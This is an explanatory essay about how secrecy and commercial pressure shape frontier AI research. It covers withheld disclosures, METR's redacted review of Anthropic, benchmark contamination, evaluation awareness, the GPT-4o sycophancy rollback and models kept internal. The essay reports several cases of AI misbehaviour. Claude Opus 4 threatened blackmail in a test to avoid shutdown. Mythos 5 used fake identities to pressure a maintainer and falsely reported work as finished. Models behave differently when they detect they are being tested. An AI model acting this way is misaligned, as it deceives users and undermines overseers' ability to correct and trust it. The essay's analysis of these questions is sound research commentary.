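### What companies stopped publishing

Outsiders used to know at least how a company had built its model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its training compute and the share of each source in its training data. The GPT-4 report of 2023 gave none of these. Two months later, Google's report on PaLM 2 withheld the model's size, which Google had published for the first PaLM. Most developers of closed models have since withheld such details too.

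Research papers have also become scarcer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to get papers approved for publication and had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Under such a rule, DeepMind's 2022 work on dividing compute between model size and data would have reached its rivals later, and the corrections to it would also have been delayed. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research on harms such as job losses, and that two of its economists had left partly for that reason. OpenAI disputed that account.

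Sometimes even the safety reports are missing or late. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a reprint of a 2025 Fortune newsletter, reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some criteria and added companies. They found companies most secretive about training data and training compute, which outsiders would need to know to attempt a replication. IBM scored 95, so a business can choose to be open, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable models.

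However, the companies disclosed some things in 2026 that they had previously kept private. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic followed with its own loss curve and the upper limit on its compute. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had listed compute among the things too commercially sensitive to share, so what the company was willing to disclose changed within seven weeks.

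Companies disclose what a model does much more readily than how they made it. Anthropic's 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, placed in a fictional company, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. The card did not show which part of the training had led to this. It brought Anthropic a good deal of abuse, and Today Headline raises the concern that other companies will conclude that it's safer to say less. A company that never ran the test would have had nothing to report, so counts of published faults are a poor guide to which company's models are worst.

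### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, has seen more of a frontier company's research than most outsiders. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute figures, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done alone. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept especially sensitive topics out of the interviews.

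METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but that number depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

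The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done over the same period without AI, so METR based its judgement on what staff said and on ruling out other explanations.

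In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a company equally fast. Suppose that half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, which AI doesn't shorten. Making the other half 12 times faster leaves 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. A sincere answer of 12 is therefore compatible with METR's estimate of 2, but also with many other estimates.

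METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he said the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

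McCandlish's second reason is serious. If the danger is that AI research goes too fast, publishing a list of what speeds it up is a bad idea. But the list is also worth a great deal of money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The redactions matter more because the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If the evidence had pointed one way, readers would have needed to trust only METR's honesty, but another competent analyst might have read this evidence differently. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust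 that METR isn't lying but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She added that publishing the evidence also lets other scientists tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones.

METR's report does not meet that standard, though METR has been open about the reasons to doubt it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also says it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computers between making models more capable and making them safer.

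Even so, the access produced a correction that no outsider could have made from public documents. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, whose central estimate was just under two. The private version said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

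The small difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

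METR's earlier reviews show that heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Reviewing Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, METR (2026) counted five redactions and thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more. METR has also been willing to find fault despite its access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions.

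### Test questions in the training data

Anyone can test a released model on a benchmark, but the result can be misleading. Developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers appear. A model trained on the answers may score well from memory. Developers try to filter out such text, but copies turn up in translations and forum discussions, and outsiders can't search the training data for them.

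Outsiders can check a benchmark result by writing new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, wrote about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school mathematics, in difficulty and number of steps, and kept them private. A model that had learned to solve such problems should have scored about the same on both sets. Some models lost up to 8% of their accuracy on the new one. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old questions tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had seen those questions in training. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing.

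That result is reassuring about the strongest models, but only for easy mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for some tasks, the original programmer's fix or details of the task description that the model should not have known. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found the five best models on this benchmark within 1.3 percentage points of one another. That is a difference of six or seven tasks, so a few remembered fixes could change the order. Amin also notes that developers report most frontier scores themselves, and that independent checks come weeks to months later.

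Private questions reduce the leakage but are harder for others to inspect, and they don't stay private from everyone. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced a striking score on the benchmark. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI held some back as a check, but outsiders had no way to confirm that OpenAI kept its promise.

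### A subject that can recognise the experiment

New questions don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mix of test transcripts and records of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the people in the study. Models have become much more capable since then and are probably better at recognizing tests.

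A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. To check whether recognition affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic in 2025 suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being in a test or an artificial situation. In some cases the model then behaved worse, so its good behaviour had depended partly on those patterns.

People respond to what they think an experiment is for, whereas an electron doesn't, though a physicist's instruments can disturb it. In the early 1960s the psychologist Martin Orne found that volunteers would add up numbers for hours, tearing up each sheet when they had finished, because they assumed that an experiment must have a point. He argued that participants try to work out what the experimenter wants and then do it. Psychologists have since learned to hide the purpose of a study, or to observe people who don't know they are in one.

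A system can behave differently when tested without having anything like human motives. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. A model may similarly have learned during reinforcement learning that certain kinds of task come with a grader, and may act differently on those tasks.

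A model may behave better when it detects a test, but it may also treat an implausible scenario as fiction and play along. A critic could therefore say that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer because it seemed to fit the story. Since the bias can go either way, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the results.

AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists. They can run the same model thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts, and they can change its internal state and see what happens. They can also study real use, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But these methods work best for people with access to the model's parameters or usage records, so the companies can correct for evaluation awareness more easily than the outsiders who are supposed to check them.

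### Which parts others can repeat

Outsiders can check results most freely on open-weight models. They can alter a network, rerun a published experiment and retrain the model on other data, and the developer can't withdraw it. With Marin's data and code, they could even repeat a whole training run, though a much smaller one than the leading companies'. Outsiders can study a closed model only while the company offers it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model on which about a hundred papers relied. It kept Codex available to researchers after they protested.

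Rivals sometimes replicate one another's results without meaning to. OpenAI kept the method behind its first reasoning model secret, but four months after that model's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar strength, with its weights and an account of how it had used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's main result, that a long reinforcement learning stage greatly improves reasoning, therefore held up with different staff, data and computers. Such replications are evidence, but they happen only for findings that are useful in a product, and rivals have little reason to publish their failures.

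Outside evaluators can check more of the work on safety. Early in 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave it their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

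Government institutes do similar work. Bot Mutiny summarises an Anthropic statement that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic would hardly have sought out this finding for publicity. A realistic test produced it, but the realism meant that the model pressured someone who had never agreed to take part.

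In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. The company can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Less trusted evaluators need the company's approval to publish, and Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could say. The companies also choose their reviewers. METR's staff can examine Anthropic's evidence about a model, but even they may not see its architecture, so they couldn't tell anyone how to rebuild it.

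## What commercial deployment adds to the research, and what it distorts

### Learning from millions of users

A few outside evaluators can study a model for some weeks, while its customers use it for months, often for purposes that neither the company nor the evaluators thought of. OpenAI treats this use as part of its research. In what it calls iterative deployment, it releases models in steps, studies how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from March 2025, describes the approach as treating safety "as a science", on the grounds that nobody can foresee every problem from theory or laboratory work alone.

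Deployment can reveal rare harms that laboratory tests miss. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million, a laboratory test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so if each of them had one conversation a week, the harm would occur about 500 times a week. Users also think of requests that testers don't, as the players of AI Dungeon did when they steered GPT-3 away from fantasy games. In 2023 OpenAI also argued that people need time to adjust to more capable systems and can discuss them better after using them.

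The method assumes that AI progresses gradually enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden step. In that case, weaker systems would offer only practice, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Researchers can test this assumption, and the record on emergent abilities supports it only partly. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

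According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, thought the statement subtly biased the company towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also disputed its account of the history. In his view, the cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage feared that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on the people who were worried, whereas a drug company must show regulators that a drug is safe enough before selling it.

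The other argument for selling models is that sales pay for the research. When Anthropic set out its strategy in 2023, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why it was offering Claude to the public, since that seemed likely only to speed up the race between companies. One wrote that if the aim was to fund safety research, Anthropic should say so. Anthropic did argue that a company focused on safety has to know how to build the latest safety research into real systems. It also hoped that other developers would invest more in alignment once they saw that it made models more valuable. In 2026 Amodei described the aim as making safety something companies compete on, though he also wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

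Frontier companies want customers because their research needs so much money. Renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $56 million, which Anthropic took in every seven or eight hours in September 2026. A charity could raise that much, but it would find it much harder to pay for the staff and the many smaller experiments that come before such a run, or to do it all again a few months later. Revenue therefore pays for research that donations probably couldn't, although a large part of it goes on running the models for customers.

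### An update that flattered its users

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic specifically defended reinforcement learning from people's preferences as real safety research that also makes money. Two years later, OpenAI had trouble with a version of this method. It had released five major updates within a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, staff made many small changes to the training, tested them separately and combined the ones that seemed to help.

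The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

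An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The total is a weighted average of the two rewards:

| Weight on the thumbs reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
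|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Two changes that each add 15 points of weight would pass if tested separately, because the honest answer still scores higher after either one. With both changes, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the combined model's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well. It has since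 called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, and over the weekend Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". By OpenAI's account, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

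OpenAI then promised to block a release over faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy, which its release process had lacked, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

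### The experiment and the warning

The A/B test was a real experiment, because OpenAI compared two versions that were in use at the same time and the result could have gone against the new one. Its weakness was that it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly by them, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, adds that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

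Doctors once made a similar mistake. In the 1980s they gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a randomised trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Measuring heartbeats in more patients would not have revealed this, and adding more users to OpenAI's A/B test would not have helped much either.

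The testers' unease was a warning that OpenAI failed to follow up. A feeling that something is off is weak evidence, but checking it would have taken little work. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, and compared the old model's answers with the new one's. They had reason to think of this because OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had listed sycophancy among the known faults of AI systems two years earlier.

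The full release was hardly an experiment, because OpenAI gave the update to everyone within two days, kept no group on the old version for comparison, and didn't tell users what to look for. The public found the fault quickly, which is a good reason for companies to release only models they can withdraw. But unlike one-in-a-million faults, which only mass use can reveal, this one appeared in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI could have found it with the right test before releasing the update to several hundred million people.

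OpenAI learned from deployment how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no laboratory test would have shown. It had seen much less of this a year earlier. It learned another lesson that August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Companies will continue to feel pressure to make their models warm and agreeable, because customers reward it.

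Within a week of the release, OpenAI published an unflattering account of its own decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called its first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. It is a better account of an error than most companies give. Still, OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and it released neither the results of the A/B test nor the weight it had put on the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't check whether that signal was the main cause.

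### Who gets the computers

Customers can also influence research before any model reaches them, by affecting which projects a company pays for. In February 2026 the Financial Times, drawing on ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to improving ChatGPT (reprinted in the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that, over several months, executives had often refused requests from staff who didn't work on language models, or had granted too little for them to test their ideas. The teams behind the image and video generators, DALL-E and Sora, felt neglected. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks.

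The report linked three departures to the change. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning models, left in January after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to learn from new data without losing what it learned before. People close to him said the company's leaders had refused him more staff and computing power. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, one of the two economists whose departures Wired had reported, had suggested that OpenAI was favouring work that promoted the company.

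Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this picture. He said that foundational research still accounted for the majority of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves and that extended beyond any single product. He also said that deployment strengthens the science "by accelerating feedback, learning loops and rigour".

Both accounts could be true, since most of OpenAI's compute could go to long-term research on language models while people with other ideas get almost none. Chen didn't define "foundational" or publish a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can test his claim. The ten employees are a small and perhaps unrepresentative group, and those who left may resent the decisions that went against them. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because the long-term research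 that the company partly credits for it was on language models, the area the critics said was getting everything.

Tworek's case is also less clearly about money than it first appears. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of language model was more promising. Sciences routinely ration expensive instruments without a commercial motive. For example, the committees that allocate observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope turn down most proposals. But those committees consist largely of astronomers from other institutions, who don't have to beat a competitor like Google within months. One former OpenAI employee described a "crazy, cut-throat race" that pushes companies towards what they already know how to do.

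The most telling remark on whether frontier AI research is a science came from a person familiar with OpenAI's research plans, who said the company was trying to treat language models as "an engineering problem". The person said it was adding compute, data and better algorithms and getting really big gains. A company can reasonably do that while the gains last, but it risks ceasing to fund the research that would explain why they might end. Anthropic also concentrates its research, and says so in its job advertisements.

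### Advertising and complaints

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned in the same month after two years as a researcher at OpenAI, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertising can be a legitimate way to pay for it. But she objected that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they think it has nothing to sell them, and that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She compared OpenAI's assurances to Facebook's early promises about privacy, which she thought Facebook had eroded under pressure from its business model.

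OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't sell conversations to advertisers. Hitzig mostly feared what would happen later, so the first advertisements couldn't prove her wrong. Her concern also matters for research, because a company that earns money from the time people spend with a chatbot has a reason to measure success by how often they return, and a model can raise that number by flattering them. The GPT-4o update scored well with users for bad reasons even before advertising was part of the business.

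Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, but it faces other commercial pressures. After customers complained about how often Mythos and Fable refused requests, it began loosening some of the safeguards from their first release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The complaints were evidence of unnecessary refusals, since customers can easily see when a model has refused something harmless. But they rarely complain when it wrongly agrees to something dangerous, so this feedback nearly always favours weaker safeguards. Anthropic would need its own tests to balance it.

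Customers can also limit what a company learns from them. Anthropic initially required business customers to let it store their data so that it could monitor the models' safety. It later introduced a system that monitors how customers use the models without storing their data. The new system is better for privacy and may catch misuse just as well, but researchers who discover a new kind of failure can't search past conversations for earlier cases if the company didn't store them.

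### Models that never leave the building

Evidence from customers covers only the models that companies release. Madison Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people there and elsewhere in the field want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

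Some strong models are used only inside the company that trained them. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. It was also less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Experience of using a model becomes more important when tests can't measure such gains, and only Anthropic's staff were getting that experience with Model 2. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that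 the company had paused the general release of all new frontier models by the end of November.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimated the gap from a chart in METR's report on Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model that most Anthropic employees could use was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on the company's capability index. On Epoch AI's similar scale, a 5-point gain would lift a model from 50% to about 74% on ARC-AGI. The gap equals a little over four months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, or a little over two months at the faster pace METR found.

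Use by staff also supplies evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed, and the company counts this as iterative deployment. Anthropic learned from its own employees' use of Mythos 5 that the model had falsely reported work as finished. A few thousand skilled colleagues may be better observers than the public of how agents behave in long programming tasks, but they are a poor sample for almost everything else. An engineer testing a model at work won't show how it affects a lonely teenager or someone in a mental health crisis, and those effects were among OpenAI's main worries about the GPT-4o update.

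The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. He thinks that developing the next generation of AI is the most dangerous use of any model, so a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less with that. Brinton argues for a similar rule. Amodei had suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a stronger one, and Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. At the faster pace, Anthropic's models gain about 1 point on the index in 14 days and about 6 in 90.

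Patel is persuasive about models that might work against their developers. If a company's monitors can't tell when a model is misbehaving, keeping it internal does little to reduce the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, and Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". But some dangers come from users. Among hundreds of millions of people, a few will repeatedly try to trick a model into helping with a weapon, and a company's own staff mostly won't. A model could therefore be too dangerous for the public but reasonably safe for employees to use.

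Patel would let companies add safeguards first, and thinks it might be sensible for public versions to refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it. Those refusals would weaken the evidence from release where he most wants it. Ninety days of public use would show how the model behaves with students, lawyers and programmers, but would reveal very little about how it behaves when helping to train another model.

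Commercial incentives have so far pushed companies to release their best models, but they could begin to push companies to hold them back. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a narrow lead may earn more by keeping its best model and using it to build products that competitors can't match. This would probably wreck the business of selling access to models, and Altman has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Patel expects the pressure to grow anyway. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards, satisfy lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as designing slides, none of which helps it develop the next one. If progress speeds up, the same delay before release will also hide a larger difference in ability between a company's internal and public models.

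Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which outsiders would get limited access through products for business, science and mathematics but wouldn't use the full model directly. The public has already seen something like this. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line without access to the model, but the proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or what the model did during them.

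## Whether stated missions change what companies do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe their revenue as a means to a larger end. Their stated missions, set out in charters, certificates of incorporation or public statements, are all for AI to benefit humanity. A company that acted on such a mission might resist some of the commercial pressure on what it studies and releases.

### How to tell whether a mission matters

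A mission has shaped a decision if the company did something that a purely commercial rival would not have done, if it gave something up to do so, and if outsiders can confirm this. The comparison with a rival excludes ordinary prudence, since any seller avoids products that would get it sued. Requiring a sacrifice excludes good works that are also profitable, and requiring outside confirmation means that a company's own press release is not enough.

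Nobody can observe Anthropic without its mission, so the best substitute is to look at what other companies did when they faced a similar choice. It is also hard to judge how much a company sacrificed, because it may benefit from the decision later. Johnson & Johnson, whose credo puts patients ahead of shareholders, recalled about 31 million bottles of its painkiller Tylenol in 1982 after someone poisoned bottles in Chicago shops. The recall cost more than $100 million, but Tylenol won back most of its customers within about a year. People still cite the recall both as proof that the credo mattered and as a model of good public relations.

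### Three missions and who can enforce them

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies' missions, legal structures and conduct. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry.

| Company | Stated mission | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation |
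| OpenAI | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | "Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation with a trust that helps to choose its directors |

Almost any decision would fit this wording. A company could cite the same mission whether it released a model for the good it will do or withheld it for the harm it might do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complain that no result could refute the strong scaling hypothesis, and the same complaint applies here. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic used the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its 318-page prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. It also told investors there that it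 could not assure them of achieving that purpose.

OpenAI made a more definite promise in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a declared public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, does little to enforce this. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but no independent auditor has to check the report. Only shareholders with 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it can sue over a neglected mission. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November,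 $2 million would buy about 18,800 shares, so any large fund could bring a case. But funds seldom sue to make a company earn less, and people affected by a model have no right to sue over the mission.

The law does more to allow companies to sacrifice profit for their missions than to require it. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because their duty was to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' interests, whereas Anthropic's board balances the two.

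Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is supposed to elect a majority of the seven directors, but according to La Nación, it chooses only three by itself. Other shareholders choose three more, in a vote that the seven founders control because a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the last director, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It also isn't clear who would make the final decision about releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule giving that decision to the board.

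OpenAI's arrangement has an outside enforcer, California's attorney general. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with the attorney general in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the company's stock, appoints and removes all the company's directors. A safety committee within the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. However, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from autumn 2026. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, considers the agreement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

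Google DeepMind has no such arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that its founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

Directors charged with protecting a company's mission can also go too far. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* summarises a paper on directors and trustees who can override investors without answering to them. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, had such directors when Unilever owned it. In 2021 they announced an end to sales by its Israeli licensee, which set off boycotts and lawsuits. Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee a permanent right to keep selling the ice cream.

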